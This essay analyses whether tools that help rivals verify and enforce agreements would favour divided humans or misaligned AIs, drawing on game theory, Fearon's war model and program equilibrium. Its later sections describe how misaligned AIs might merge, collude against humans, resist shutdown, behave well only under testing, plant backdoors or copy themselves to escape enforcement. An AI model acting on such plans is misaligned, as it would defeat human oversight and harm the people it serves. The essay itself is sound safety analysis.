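# Whether coordination technology helps divided humans more than unified AI agents

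## Divided humans, unified AIs and the tools that help rivals cooperate

Coordination technology is any tool that makes it easier for parties who do not fully trust each other to reach, check and keep agreements. A simple example is an inspector's tamper-proof seal on a nuclear store, and a more advanced one would be an AI system that audits a company's records for a competitor. Researchers who study the long-term risks of AI disagree about whom such tools would help most. The humans who want to keep influence over the future belong to rival states, firms and groups. Misaligned AI systems, which pursue goals their developers and users did not intend and would reject, might act together. If they do, easier cooperation would seem to favor humans, because a side that is already united has little to gain from it. But misaligned AIs may have divisions of their own, and they could use the same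 tools to unite or to make credible threats.

### Why 99% of the resources might mean 99% of the influence

In 2019 the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano illustrated the human side's problem with a hypothetical case in which misaligned AI controls 1% of the world's resources and humans control the other 99%. He asked whether humans could expect to end up with 99% of the influence over the long-run future.

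Christiano drew on an argument by Jessica Taylor, another AI safety researcher, that divided humans can keep their share of influence. If the humans split into 99 groups, each with as many resources as the AI, and each group pursues influence as effectively as the AI does, there are 100 players in identical positions. By symmetry, each should expect 1% of the influence, so the human groups together should expect 99%.

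Taylor's proof, in *strategies for coalitions in unit sum games*, concerns games in which players compete for a fixed prize. Each player picks an action and receives a share of the prize. No share is negative, and the shares add up to one. They may also depend on some fact about the world that nobody knows in advance. The game is symmetric, so if two players swap actions, they also swap shares. Taylor showed that, for any whole number *k* above one, a coalition with at least (*k* − 1)/*k* of the players can secure at least (*k* − 1)/*k* of the prize on average, whatever the unknown fact turns out to be, provided it knows the other side's policy. In Christiano's example, *k* is 100. The majority divides itself into *k* − 1 groups of the minority's size, and each group draws its actions independently from the same probability distribution that the minority uses. The minority is then one of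 *k* equivalent groups and can expect no more than 1/*k* of the prize.

This guarantee gives the majority at most its proportional share, and less when the numbers do not divide evenly. If humans held 65% and the AI 35%, humans could form only one full group of the AI's size, and their guaranteed share would drop to half. A commenter on Taylor's post pointed out that the bound is tight, because in some games a coalition of almost two-thirds can get no more than half.

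However, the policy only requires people to cooperate within each of the 99 groups, and the groups never need to talk to one another. Humans therefore need more cooperation when the AI coalition is larger. If the coalition has 1% of the world economy, each human group needs to be about the size of the Dutch economy, and countries of that size mostly stay united. If its share were 20%, humans would need four groups, each larger than any national economy except that of the United States.

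A small game shows why cooperation inside each group matters. Four players each put a dollar into a pot and choose red or blue at the same moment. A player who is alone on a colour takes the whole pot; otherwise everyone gets their dollar back. Two of the players are AIs that agree beforehand to choose different colours. The other two are humans who cannot consult each other, so they choose at random. Half the time the humans choose the same colour, which leaves one AI alone on the other colour, and it wins all four dollars. Otherwise everyone gets their dollar back. On average, the AIs end up with three dollars and the humans with one, half of what they put in. If the humans can also agree to choose different colours, each colour has two players in every round and nobody loses money.

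The symmetry argument rests on a premise that Christiano called the "strategy-stealing assumption," borrowing a term from game theory. It holds that for any strategy a misaligned AI could use to gain lasting influence, a human group of similar size has a comparable strategy that would win it a similar amount of flexible influence. Influence is flexible if the group can decide later what to use it for, which matters because people do not yet know what they want in the very long run. Christiano's idea is that humans can find equally good plans with the help of AI systems that do serve them, without having to watch a misaligned AI and copy its moves.

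It is less clear that they can than the proof suggests. Taylor noted that everyone in the theorem chooses from the same set of actions, while in the real world the best way to gain resources depends on an agent's situation, and it is not obvious how to translate another agent's policy into one's own situation. The theorem also treats what the two sides are competing for as fixed, but a war can destroy much of it, which allows strategies that the theorem leaves out.

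### When the AIs cooperate better than the humans

Christiano listed eleven ways in which the assumption could fail. Coordination technology bears most directly on the ninth, "short-term unity and coordination". An AI's goals may be easier to write down than a human's, and two AIs with explicit goals could agree on an explicit compromise and pursue it from then on. Humans who want to keep their options open have a harder job, because they must set up a way to govern whatever they produce together. The misaligned AIs could therefore form a single, very efficient coalition with their 1%, while the humans fail to form 99 coalitions to match it.

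How much damage this does depends on the cohesion gap, which is how much harder it is for the humans to cooperate than for the AIs, and on whether the AIs' advantage compounds. If unity gave the AIs a one-time doubling of the influence they got from their resources, their share of influence would rise from 1% to about 2%, which humans could tolerate. But if the AIs started with 1% of all resources and unity let their resources grow by 10% a year while the humans' grew by 5%, the AIs would catch up in about a century.

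Christiano thought the problem was bounded, both by how much efficiency a large coalition really gains and by how well humans can govern shared resources. He did not expect it to be a big problem, and he named several arrangements that humans could use:

- They could hold a lottery. Many small holders pool their resources and one of them wins control of the lot, with odds in proportion to what each put in. Everyone's expected share stays the same, and the winner has nobody left to bargain with. The draw can also wait until people have grown wiser and struck deals about what any winner would do.
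- They could divide the gains of a joint venture equitably and negotiate afterwards about how to use them.
- They could add votes that overrule certain uses of the common resources, or hand some decisions to parties whom everyone trusts.

Christiano added that many of these arrangements work much better among people who have fairly similar preferences, or who at least trust one another to behave decently. That is a demanding condition, because a lottery among rival states achieves little if the losers refuse to hand over their stakes, or if a likely winner demands concessions in return for not doing something terrible with the prize. His remedies are plausible to the extent that humans can check and enforce them, which coordination technology is supposed to help them do.

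### What cooperation costs

The economist Ronald Coase listed these costs in 1960 and repeated the list in *The Firm, the Market, and the Law* (1988). Anyone who wants to make a deal has to find out whom to deal with, tell them the terms, negotiate, draw up a contract, and check that the other side keeps to it. Carl Dahlman condensed the list into the costs of search and information, bargaining and decision, and policing and enforcement.

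Coase used these costs to explain why firms exist. A firm grows while organising work under one management is cheaper than buying it piece by piece on the market, and it stops growing when the two costs are equal. A unified AI actor would resemble a firm that could expand without its internal costs ever reaching the cost of using the market.

Coase wrote mainly about traders who could rely on courts, or on the rules of an exchange that could expel cheats. Rival states often have neither, so they also hold back resources and stay ready in case a partner turns on them. Adding this precaution to the list, and separating checking from enforcing, gives five coordination costs. The table applies them to two rival AI developers that would both like to slow down but will only do so together.

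| Cost | What it means for the two developers | Tools that cut it |
|---|---|---|
| Finding partners | Learning whether the rival would slow down too, without looking weak by asking | Privacy tools |
| Bargaining | Settling the length and terms of the pause without disclosing how far ahead one is | Privacy tools |
| Checking | Learning whether the rival has carried on training in secret | Verification tools, with privacy tools to protect trade secrets |
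| Enforcing | Making sure that a developer who cheats pays for it | Commitment tools |
| Guarding against betrayal | Keeping spare chips and staff ready in case the rival breaks out | Verification and commitment tools together |

### Three kinds of tool

A verification tool lets one party check what another has done or is doing. *Sketches of some defense-favoured coordination tech*, by Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, describes an AI auditor that two organisations, A and B, hire jointly. They first agree on the questions, for instance whether A has run any AI training job above an agreed size. The auditor goes through A's data, asks for anything that seems missing, and writes a report for both sides. The report answers the questions and gives the auditor's view of whether it had proper access and whether anyone tried to mislead it. The operators then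 delete A's data from the auditor's servers. Using the auditor makes checking easier and lets B keep a smaller reserve in case A betrays it. Forethought considers this one of the harder tools to build, because the useful versions must be very reliable and a dishonest A might show the auditor a fake set of records.

Privacy tools let parties use secret information, or prove facts about it, without revealing the rest. Forethought's example is a neutral AI mediator that hears each side's private position and passes none of it on. Say that developer A would accept a pause of up to nine months and developer B wants at least six. Neither will admit this to the other, so direct talks may collapse even though a deal is possible. A mediator who knows both figures can propose seven months. This makes bargaining easier but doesn't remove every obstacle, since impossibility theorems show that parties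 will sometimes do better by lying to the mediator. Forethought hopes only to make such lies rarely worthwhile.

A commitment tool lets a party bind itself in advance, so that others can believe its promises or threats. Forethought sketches AI arbitration linked to an escrow account, which holds money until someone settles a question. Each developer might deposit a billion dollars. If the arbitrator finds that one broke the pause, the account automatically pays that developer's deposit to the other, with no need for a court in either country. A developer would then lose money on any breach worth less than a billion dollars, as long as the arbitrator would catch it. This lowers the cost of enforcement. Current language models can handle basic versions of the arbitrator's work, such as reading the contract and gathering evidence, but Forethought does not think they are neutral enough for the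 full version.

Other writers expect AI to lower these costs across the economy. In *Coasean Bargaining at Scale*, Seb Krier imagines 10,000 residents whose AI agents respond to a factory's plan to pollute more by forming a bargaining bloc almost instantly and naming a single price. Today most of those residents would never find one another. They are in the same position, on a small scale, as the humans in Christiano's example, a scattered majority facing one organised actor. Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025) are more guarded in *The Coasean Singularity*. They agree that AI agents lower the costs of search, communication, contracting and enforcement, but they expect new frictions such as congestion and leave the net effect on welfare as an empirical question. Krier also concedes that those who hold political power cannot credibly promise not to exploit it later. Faster negotiation does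 not solve this problem, which matters a great deal for rivals of unequal strength.

### What "unified" can mean

All of this assumes that the AIs have little need for the tools themselves. That depends on what makes them unified, and writers use the word for three quite different situations. Whether the tools help divided humans more than AIs may depend on the situation.

"Unified AIs" sometimes means many copies of one model. Copies run on the same weights, the learned numbers that determine a model's behaviour, so each can predict the others fairly well and has less need to check on them. If the copies also want the same outcome, coordination technology adds little for them, and the case that it favours humans is strongest. But identical weights do not guarantee a shared goal. Two copies that each care about finishing their own task become rivals when their tasks conflict. Krier expects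 a good deal of variety even among agents built from a few base models, because running a huge general model for every job is expensive and companies will adapt smaller versions to particular uses.

"Unified AI" can also mean several AIs that have replaced themselves with one agent that serves a compromise between their goals. The merged agent has almost no difficulty coordinating internally, but merging is harder, since each AI must make sure that the others have really handed over their resources and that the new agent will honour the compromise. Verification and commitment tools could therefore turn separate AIs into a unified actor.

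The loosest kind of unity is an alliance of AIs that keep their different goals. Such an alliance faces the same five costs as a human coalition, so the tools help both sides, and the outcome depends on which side had higher costs to begin with and which can use the tools better. AIs may be better at using them. The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that works to prevent catastrophic failures of cooperation between powerful AIs, suggests that an AI might deploy subagents that must follow instructions open to audit. In a prisoner's dilemma, where each party gains by cheating whatever the other does but both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual cheating, such a subagent could follow the rule "cooperate if and only if the other side has committed to this same rule". Each AI could then read the other's instructions before acting. Two governments can exchange treaties and inspectors, but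 they can't let each other read their decision-making in this way.

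## The case that the tools help divided humans more

The case that humans would gain more starts from the tightest kind of unity, in which the AIs share one goal and trust each other. It has four steps:

1. Groups pay coordination costs because their members want different things or do not trust one another. Coordination technology lowers these costs.
2. A unified actor has almost no such costs inside itself.
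3. If both sides have equal access to the tools, the human coalition therefore saves a lot and the unified actor saves very little.
4. The cohesion gap narrows, and humans end up with more influence than they would have had without the tools.

The argument combines ideas that several writers developed for other purposes, and none of them makes the whole argument. The first step has the most support. In June 2026 the Center for Humane Technology, a nonprofit that studies the social effects of technology, argued that nuclear rivals agreed on limits largely because someone had built tools to count warheads and track enriched uranium. It wants similar tools for AI. Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) write more cautiously, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, that whether AI agreements are politically feasible can depend on whether states can verify them. The second step draws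 on the worry about united AIs in Christiano's *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019). The equal access in the third step is only an assumption. The fourth step needs some arithmetic, because a narrower gap does not automatically mean more influence.

### Why rivals fight when a deal would suit both

War is the most destructive way for cooperation to fail, so it is a good test of the first step. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, the political scientist James Fearon (1995) asked why rational states fight when war destroys things they could have shared.

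In Fearon's example, two states have to divide $100. Either can go to war instead, which costs each of them $20 and gives each a 50% chance of taking the whole sum. War is therefore worth $30 to each side on average. Both sides prefer any split that leaves each with more than $30, so the range of possible deals is $40 wide, the same as the combined cost of the war. Fearon proved that a range like this always exists if war is costly, the stakes can be divided and neither side likes to gamble. He notes that economists use the same reasoning to explain why people go to court when they could have settled.

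One reason the two states may fail to agree on one of these deals is that each knows things about its own strength and resolve that the other does not. If each is certain it would win, each values war at $80, and no division of $100 can satisfy both. They could solve this by sharing what they know, but each also wants a good deal, so it has a reason to bluff. If a state softened its demands whenever its rival claimed to be ready to fight, the rival would make that claim whether or not it was true, and the claim would carry no information. A state can make its warning believable by taking on a burden that a bluffer would not accept, such as mobilising troops, but mobilising can also start the war.

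Fearon's historical example is the Russo-Japanese War of 1904. Russian leaders were almost certain they could win, while Japan's chief of staff put Japan's chances at fifty-fifty if it attacked immediately. The Japanese had better intelligence about Russian forces in the region, and they knew how much their own army had improved. Telling the Russians this might have won concessions. But the Russians had no reason to take Japan's word for it, and explaining how Japan planned to win would have made winning harder.

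A verification tool and a privacy tool together could help in a case like this. If both governments had trusted a neutral auditor to examine Japan's army and plans and report only the odds, Russia might have offered better terms. The tools would help less with judging resolve. Two states can agree on who would win and still fight because one misjudges how much the other is willing to suffer. In July 1914 Russia's foreign minister told the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate Austrian military measures against Serbia. The warning had little effect because German leaders expected Russia to bluster. An auditor can count divisions or chips, but it can't find a government's willingness to bear losses in its files, and the government itself may not know how much it would bear.

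### Deals that nobody can promise to keep

Even states that know everything about each other can go to war if one of them would later have a reason to break a deal between them. Fearon calls this a commitment problem and describes three versions of it.

In the simplest case, striking first gives a large advantage. If whoever attacks first in the $100 example wins 75% of the time, attacking first is worth $55 to either state, and no division of $100 can give both that much. Fearon compares them to two gunslingers who would each rather live in peace than fight a duel, but would most like to shoot the other in the back. Repeated dealings don't help, because the loser isn't around to retaliate.

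A shift in power can have the same result. Suppose the states in the example, A and B, divide $100 every year for ten years, and a war in the first year would settle all ten. War now is worth $480 to each (half of $1,000, minus $20). An even split every year would give each $500, so both should prefer peace. But suppose A is growing stronger, and from the second year B's chance of winning a war will be only 10%. War would then be worth $70 to B (10% of $900, minus $20), and A would have no reason to offer it more than that for the remaining nine years. Even if A gives up the whole of the first year's $100, B gets only $170 from peace. B does better to attack at once, to avoid the terms it would have to accept later, even though A has no plan to attack.

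The third version arises when states bargain over something that is itself a source of power. In 1939 Finland refused to give the Soviet Union some tiny islands that Stalin seems to have thought necessary to defend Leningrad. One of the main reasons was that the Finns feared he would use the islands to press for more. Advanced chips and model weights are also sources of power, so a developer who gives some up in a deal is weaker in the next negotiation.

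Better information does not solve these problems. They call for commitment tools, and some suit them better than others. An escrow deposit, for instance, would not deter a developer who expects cheating to bring permanent dominance. A more promising approach is to keep the deal from shifting power. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* outlines a proposal by Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the AI forecast *AI 2027*, for an agreement between the United States and China. If the agreement broke down, the countries would lose the computing capacity built since it began, for instance through kill switches under the rival's control. Neither could then use the agreement to build a lead and leave with it. Fearon describes an older method with the same purpose, in which European powers that gained territory sometimes let their rivals make matching gains, so that nobody had a reason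 to attack them. However, the kill switches would have to work on machines in the other country, whose engineers would have years to look for a way to disable them.

*Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies Fearon's account to AI and concludes that private information and, especially, commitment problems create a significant risk of pre-emptive war. If so, tools that only let rivals inspect each other would leave most of the danger in place.

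Some stakes also seem impossible to divide, such as which of two princes gets a throne. Fearon considers this a weaker explanation, because states can usually pay each other, add other issues to the deal, take turns or draw lots. Mafia families have reportedly used lotteries to allocate construction contracts and avoid a war. Robert Powell (2006), another political scientist, goes further, arguing that indivisible stakes are really commitment problems. This is plausible because a lottery gives both sides a fair chance at a prize they can't split, but only works if the loser accepts the result. Making the draw tamper-proof is easier than making the loser comply, which would still require a commitment tool.

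Fearon's account also supports the second step of the argument. States bluff and break promises because each wants a larger share for itself. Two parts of an AI system that share one goal have no reason to care which of them holds a resource, so neither gains by misleading the other or breaking a deal. The account is also limited because Fearon treats each state as a single rational actor. Real states contain factions, and leaders may benefit from a war while soldiers and citizens suffer. Fearon thinks such causes are very important in practice. A tool that helps two governments trust each other does not remove a leader's reasons for preferring war.

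### What verification cannot supply

In early 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a complete ban on nuclear tests. Seismologists could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake, so the two sides discussed on-site inspections. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered three a year and the Americans wanted seven. Mark Daley (2026) points out in *Proving the Negative* that neither figure came from a technical expert. Each was a political judgement about how much doubt a government should accept. The treaty the two countries signed later that year left out underground tests, the only kind that needed intrusive inspection. This qualifies the Center for Humane Technology's version of nuclear history, because governments still had to decide whether what technology allowed them to find out was enough.

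Daley, the chief AI officer at Western University in Canada, examines a possible agreement in which the United States and China would each declare every AI training run above a certain size and let the other monitor it. Inspectors who check that a run stayed below the limit might also learn how quickly a country can mobilise its computing power and which facilities do national-security work. A government that fears this will restrict access, which leaves doubt about compliance. Domestic opponents of the agreement can use that doubt to demand more inspection, which makes the original fear worse.

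Better monitoring technology can speed up this cycle, because an AI system that detects a banned training run can also infer secrets from harmless-looking records, including ones stored years earlier. A verification tool may therefore make it easier to check compliance but harder to guard against betrayal. Daley proposes designing systems that separate evidence of compliance from other information and let the inspected country confirm what information left the building. Researchers have measured and reduced such leaks in six narrow verification tasks, but nobody yet knows whether this would work across a whole agreement against a hostile state.

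Daley also warns that verification "cannot manufacture a mutual interest in restraint where none exists." A country that expects its lead in AI to bring lasting dominance gains nothing by letting a rival monitor it. It might reconsider if it believed that misaligned AI could take power from everyone, including the leading country. The tools don't create that belief, though some might help rivals agree on what the evidence shows.

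### Carl Shulman on AI and international agreements

Carl Shulman, who studies the long-term effects of AI, said in an interview with the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours that AI could help people agree on facts. He expects that if political opponents or rival countries each trained a model to make accurate predictions, and used tools that look inside the model to find what it treats as true, their models would give the same answers. A minister could then trust a forecast because the other side's scientists had reached it independently.

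It would be even more useful for two rival governments to trust the same model. Shulman thinks this is relatively easy once AI is mature, since each country could use textbook methods to build its own adviser. It is much harder while one country or company is well ahead. The country that is behind cannot properly assess the leader's system, and the leader may not want to hand over the model's weights because its bargaining power comes from the model.

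Sharing the weights might not be enough either. A developer can train a model to behave normally until it receives a secret signal and then switch loyalties. Shulman compares this with commercial software, since Russian or Chinese security agencies can't find every hidden flaw in a copy of Windows. Inspecting the source code and training data helps, because it gives a cheat more places where they might slip up, but people have planted vulnerabilities even in open-source projects. Shulman wants governments to fund research on detecting such backdoors, and thinks they have strong reasons to do so anyway, since no army wants AI systems that a contractor could turn against it.

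In the meantime, the weaker side could have its own AI cross-examine the stronger side's. This could work because checking an argument can be easier than coming up with it. The stronger AI would have to follow rules that make lying difficult, such as announcing its hypotheses before an experiment, letting cameras record the work and giving consistent answers. Shulman says only that this might bridge the gap "on some critical questions."

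Shulman also thinks that a good agreement would be very valuable. An international deal that controls the pace of progress around the time AI fully automates AI research might be the best of the situations he considers. A race between large blocs in which one has a comfortable lead might be second best, and a close race between companies might be the worst. He did not sign the open letter calling for a six-month pause in AI development, partly because a voluntary pause gives influence to whoever ignores it, but he was much more favourable to a binding agreement among the great powers.

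This supports the first step of the argument, though Shulman doesn't discuss whether the tools would help divided humans more than unified AIs. His account of timing raises a problem for the third step. If rivals find it hardest to trust a shared AI while one of them is far ahead, humans may lack the best tools when a misaligned AI could first compete with them. AIs that already trust each other would not have to wait for that trust to develop.

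### A simple model of influence

The following model shows how cheaper cooperation could turn into more influence. It is an illustration, and the numbers are invented. Let *h* be the human side's share of all resources and *a* the AI side's share. Humans lose a fraction *c* of their resources to coordination costs and the AIs lose a fraction *k*. Each side's influence is proportional to what it has left:

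human share of influence = *h*(1 − *c*) / [*h*(1 − *c*) + *a*(1 − *k*)]

Suppose that humans hold 60% of the resources and lose half of them to coordination problems, while AIs hold 40% and lose 5%. Humans can then use 30% of the total and AIs 38%, so the human share of influence is 30/68, or 44%. If a new tool cuts both sides' losses by 40%, the human loss falls from 50% to 30% and the AI loss from 5% to 3%. Humans can then use 42% of the total and AIs 38.8%, which raises the human share of influence to 52%.

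The tool does not always have to help humans. Dividing the top and bottom of the formula by *h*(1 − *c*) gives

human share of influence = 1 / [1 + (*a*/*h*) × (1 − *k*)/(1 − *c*)]

The resource shares are fixed, so the human share rises only if (1 − *k*)/(1 − *c*) falls. This means the fraction of their resources that humans can use, (1 − *c*), has to grow by a larger factor than the fraction that the AIs can use, (1 − *k*). In the example, the human fraction grows from 0.5 to 0.7, a factor of 1.4, and the AI fraction grows from 0.95 to 0.97, a factor of about 1.02. Whenever a tool reduces the fraction each side cannot use by the same percentage, the side with the larger unusable fraction gains more.

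Even a tool that eliminated the AIs' coordination losses would only raise their usable fraction from 95% to 100%. Humans would gain relative to the AIs if the same tool cut their own loss from 50% to 47%. If the AIs kept the tool to themselves, the human share would fall from about 44% to 43%. The AIs could gain much more from the tool if they were divided and had high coordination losses.

### Where the model could mislead

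The example assumes that the tool works equally well on every source of loss. If half of the human loss comes from sources the tool cannot reduce, such as uncertainty about resolve or leaders who prefer a fight, a 40% cut to the other half lowers the human loss only to 40%. The human share then rises to 48%, still below the AIs' share.

The model also counts everything that humans save as influence for the human coalition. In reality, humans will use some of it in their dealings with each other. Two companies that use the tools to fix prices cooperate better, but this does not strengthen the human side against a misaligned AI. The model also leaves out humans who make their own deals with the AIs.

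Another simplification is that the resource shares stay fixed. If the AIs' resources doubled relative to the humans' while governments argued about whom to trust with the tools, the human share would be 35% even after humans adopted the tools, below the 44% they started with. Humans could therefore lose more from delay than they gain from the tools.

The value of influence also depends on how people use it. In a comment on Christiano's post, the writer Wei Dai objected that people make many mistakes about how to reach their own goals, and that an AI that respects those mistakes will do worse than one that corrects them. Humans with better tools for cooperating could still cooperate on a bad plan.

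Finally, the model divides influence in proportion to usable resources, but some contests give most of the prize to whoever is slightly ahead. A race to control a decisive technology might work this way. Squaring each side's usable resources before comparing them is a simple way to represent this. In the original example, the tool then raises the human share from 38% to 54%, about twice the percentage-point gain in the proportional version. The table compares the two versions.

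| Case | Human loss | AI loss | Human share, proportional | Human share, winner takes most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the tool | 50% | 5% | 44% | 38% |
| Tool cuts both sides' costs by 20% | 40% | 4% | 48% | 47% |
| Tool cuts both sides' costs by 40% | 30% | 3% | 52% | 54% |
| Tool cuts AI costs by 40%, and only the half of human costs it can reach | 40% | 3% | 48% | 46% |
| Only the AIs get the tool, and it removes all their costs | 50% | 0% | 43% | 36% |
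| No coordination costs on either side | 0% | 0% | 60% | 69% |

A tool that cuts everyone's costs by 20% narrows the cohesion gap from 45 percentage points to 36 and helps humans in both versions. But humans are still behind, and would still get nothing if the winner took everything. With these resource shares, they draw level only when the tool cuts both sides' costs by about 29%. Even the 40% cut leaves a gap of 27 points, and humans still have less than the 60% of influence their resources would give them if they were as united as the AIs.

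## The case that misaligned AIs would use the tools to unite

A tool that helps rival states trust each other might also help rival AIs do so. Wei Dai has argued since 2008 that AIs could cooperate far more easily than people, mainly because they could merge. If Dai is right, coordination technology could help several weak misaligned AIs combine into a strong opponent.

### Why AIs might merge instead of trading

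Dai (2008), in *trade or merge?*, begins with two companies that want to work together. If they trade, they have to haggle and enforce contracts, and they miss some good deals because each hides information from the other. If they merge, they avoid some of these costs, but the merged company has agency costs for as long as it exists. Agency costs are the losses a firm suffers when its managers and employees serve their own interests instead of the firm's.

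Dai suggests that two AIs could merge by building a third to pursue a weighted average of their goals, then giving it all their information and property. The founders would have to check the new AI only once, while building it, which Dai thinks is much easier than finding out what code an existing AI is running. Any society of AIs might therefore merge voluntarily into a single agent.

AIs that cannot merge could each rewrite themselves to pursue the same compromise. Dai thought they might need a trusted third party to enforce the agreement. If so, the process could stop at two blocs, because no third party would be left to enforce an agreement between them.

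Dai returned to the idea in *Strategic implications of AIs' ability to coordinate at low cost* (2019). The economist Robin Hanson had hoped that AIs would keep the peace among themselves with the same laws that protect human property, letting people live comfortably in a kind of retirement. Dai replied that AIs that can merge don't need laws to keep the peace, so preserving today's laws would probably not protect people.

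According to the same post, an AI that lets people shut it down or change it probably could not merge with an AI that doesn't. If merging is a large competitive advantage, AIs that remain under human control would lack it.

AIs could also make coordination easier without merging. In *AGI will drastically increase economies of scale*, Dai suggests that copies of one AI could profitably run much larger parts of the economy than any company does now. This would work even for AIs without explicit goals, such as copies that all obey one person. Some humans could therefore gain, although this would concentrate power in whoever the copies obey.

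### How two AIs would merge

Suppose AI A controls 60 units of resources and AI B controls 40. A war between them would destroy 30 units, and A would have a 60% chance of winning the remaining 70. War is therefore worth 42 units to A on average and 28 to B, and both would prefer a merger that gives them more than that. They could proceed in four steps:

1. They agree on how much weight the successor will give to each AI's goal.
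2. They write the successor's program together, and each checks that it will pursue the agreed mixture.
3. They build the successor in a place that both can inspect, so that neither can swap in a different program or add a backdoor.
4. They transfer their chips, money, data and passwords to the successor and shut themselves down.

The first step is hard because a successor built to value both goals may pursue only one. Suppose the AIs give A's goal a weight of 0.6 and B's a weight of 0.4, both goals are equally easy to advance, and each AI wants as much of its own goal as possible. Each unit of resources the successor uses on A's goal adds 0.6 to its score, while a unit used on B's adds only 0.4. It would use everything on A's goal, and B would do better to fight.

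The AIs can solve this with a lottery that gives the successor a 60% chance of serving only A's goal and a 40% chance of serving only B's. On average A gets 60 units and B gets 40, which is better than war for both. They may not need the lottery if each extra unit matters less to an AI than the one before, because the successor then scores best by serving both goals. They still need a common scale, since B could otherwise double its goal's influence by doubling the numbers it reports.

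The last two steps require the same tools that human rivals need. Whichever AI hands over its resources first is exposed if the other then refuses, so the AIs would want a commitment tool that releases both sides' resources at the same moment. Each AI would also need a verification tool to find resources the other has not declared.

### Programs that read each other's code

AIs might also cooperate without merging, if they can read each other's code. For example, in a prisoner's dilemma played only once, two players each get $2 if both cooperate and nothing if both cheat. If only one cheats, the cheater gets $3 and the other loses $1. Two rational players would both cheat and get nothing.

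In *Program Equilibrium*, Tennenholtz (2004) changed the game by having each player submit a computer program that can read the other player's program before it acts. Suppose both submit the same program, which cooperates if the other program is identical to it and cheats otherwise. The programs match, so both cooperate and each player gets $2. If one player submits a different program, the other player's program cheats, and the player who switched gets nothing at best. Neither player can gain by switching alone, and Tennenholtz calls such a pair of programs a program equilibrium.

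Tennenholtz also proved, more generally, that programs of this sort can sustain any outcome the game allows, as long as each player gets at least as much as they could secure if everyone else were trying to minimize their payoff. This makes agreements much easier to enforce, but the players still have to choose which agreement to make. If they are dividing a prize, a 90–10 split may be just as stable as an even one.

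Cooperation that depends on exactly matching code is fragile. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) points out that adding a comment to one copy of the program makes the other copy cheat, even though the comment doesn't change what the program does. Two AIs from different developers would almost never have identical code.

*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) studies a more flexible program called FairBot, which looks for a mathematical proof that its opponent will cooperate with it, then cooperates if it finds one and cheats if it doesn't. As long as the proof system is reliable, nobody can exploit FairBot, because it never cooperates with an opponent that cheats it.

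When two FairBots meet, each seems to be waiting for the other. A result in logic called Löb's theorem resolves this. Under the theorem, if a proof system can show that a statement would be true if it were provable, it can prove the statement. Take the statement "both FairBots cooperate". If it had a proof, each FairBot would find the proof and cooperate, making the statement true. The proof system can show this from the two programs' code, so by Löb's theorem the proof does exist. Both programs find it and cooperate, even if different people wrote them in different programming languages.

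FairBot also cooperates with a program that cooperates with everyone, even though it would earn more by cheating. Barasz and colleagues designed PrudentBot to take advantage of such opponents. It cooperates only if it can also prove that its opponent would cheat a program that always cheats.

A program can also simulate its opponent, but two programs that simulate each other can run forever. *Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) avoids this with a program that cooperates immediately with some small probability, and otherwise simulates its opponent's response to it and copies that. The small chance of cooperating immediately eventually ends the chain of simulations.

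These results could favour AIs over humans. FairBot cheats any opponent it can prove nothing about, and nobody can prove how a government will behave. AIs that followed such rules could trust each other and still have no reason to trust people.

It is less clear that the results apply to real AI systems, whose behaviour depends on billions of learned numbers. The AIs could write short programs to act for them. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, found that language models could usually tell from a program's code whether it would keep cooperating with a partner that always cooperates. The best model was right 84% of the time even after the researchers scrambled all the names in the code. However, an AI that submits a readable program must also show that the program controls what the AI does.

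Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, studied programs that have only partial information about each other. They proved that if both players can change what their programs do without changing what the other side sees, the only stable outcomes are those of the ordinary game. In a single prisoner's dilemma, both cheat. An AI that can recognise tests and behave well only during them can change its behaviour unseen in this way. AIs would therefore need to know how their partners behave outside tests, which human inspectors also want to know about AIs.

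### Objections to cheap cooperation

Several readers challenged Dai's 2019 post. One doubted that AIs would have explicit goals to combine, because a neural network's goals may be spread through the network and hard to write down. Dai answered that two AIs could combine their goals without writing them down, by finding the part of each network that encodes its goals and building a successor that aims for a weighted average of what the two parts produce. Dai expected AIs that could do this to outcompete similarly capable AIs that could not.

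This reply is about which AIs would win in the long run. It gives little reason to think that the first dangerous AIs, which may determine whether humans keep their influence, will have goals they can extract. Competition may also take a long time to favour AIs that can merge.

The same reader suggested that AIs might also find it harder than people to keep agreements. People have bodies, which makes it hard to hide from a government that wants to punish them. An AI can copy itself to a computer anywhere in the world, which may make it easier to break a promise and escape. Dai responded with a general argument that AI designers can search a much wider range of possible minds than biological evolution could, and that some of those minds will be much better at cooperating than humans.

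Even if that is true, hidden copies remain a problem. Merging helps somewhat, because an AI that has handed over its resources has little left to fight with. But a copy running on rented servers could start gathering resources again. To rule this out, the AIs would have to track most of the world's computing power, as governments would have to do to enforce a pause in AI development.

Another reader argued that deciding how to share the gains is a big obstacle to human cooperation, and that AIs face it too. Dai thought enforcement was usually the larger problem. Big companies waste effort on office politics and monitoring staff because no one can enforce a deal in which everybody stops shirking and playing politics.

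The reader replied that wars only happen when two sides disagree about who would win. Dai gave a counterexample in which country A has a 90% chance of conquering country B, in a war that would cost each of them $1 trillion. They could save the money by rolling a ten-sided die to decide the outcome instead. But if nothing binds A to the result, it can attack anyway after losing the roll. That raises B's overall chance of being conquered from 90% to 99%, so B has no reason to agree to the roll.

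Dai is right that the two countries need enforcement, but even with it they would still have to decide who gets what. Tennenholtz's theorem shows that many different agreements can be stable once programs can enforce them. AIs that understand their own goals might use a formula to choose a fair agreement, though each would gain by misreporting its goals if the others could not check. A privacy tool that confirms facts about an AI's goals without revealing everything else might help AIs as much as it helps human negotiators.

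### Whether rival AIs would side with each other

Some people hope to use the AIs' different goals against them, for example by rewarding each AI for reporting on the others. *A Common-Sense Case For Mutually-Misaligned AGIs Allying Against Humans* argues that this plan would fail even if the AIs felt no loyalty to one another. They could agree to build a joint successor once humans are out of the way. Humans could not safely join such an agreement, because they would not know how to check whether the successor shared their values.

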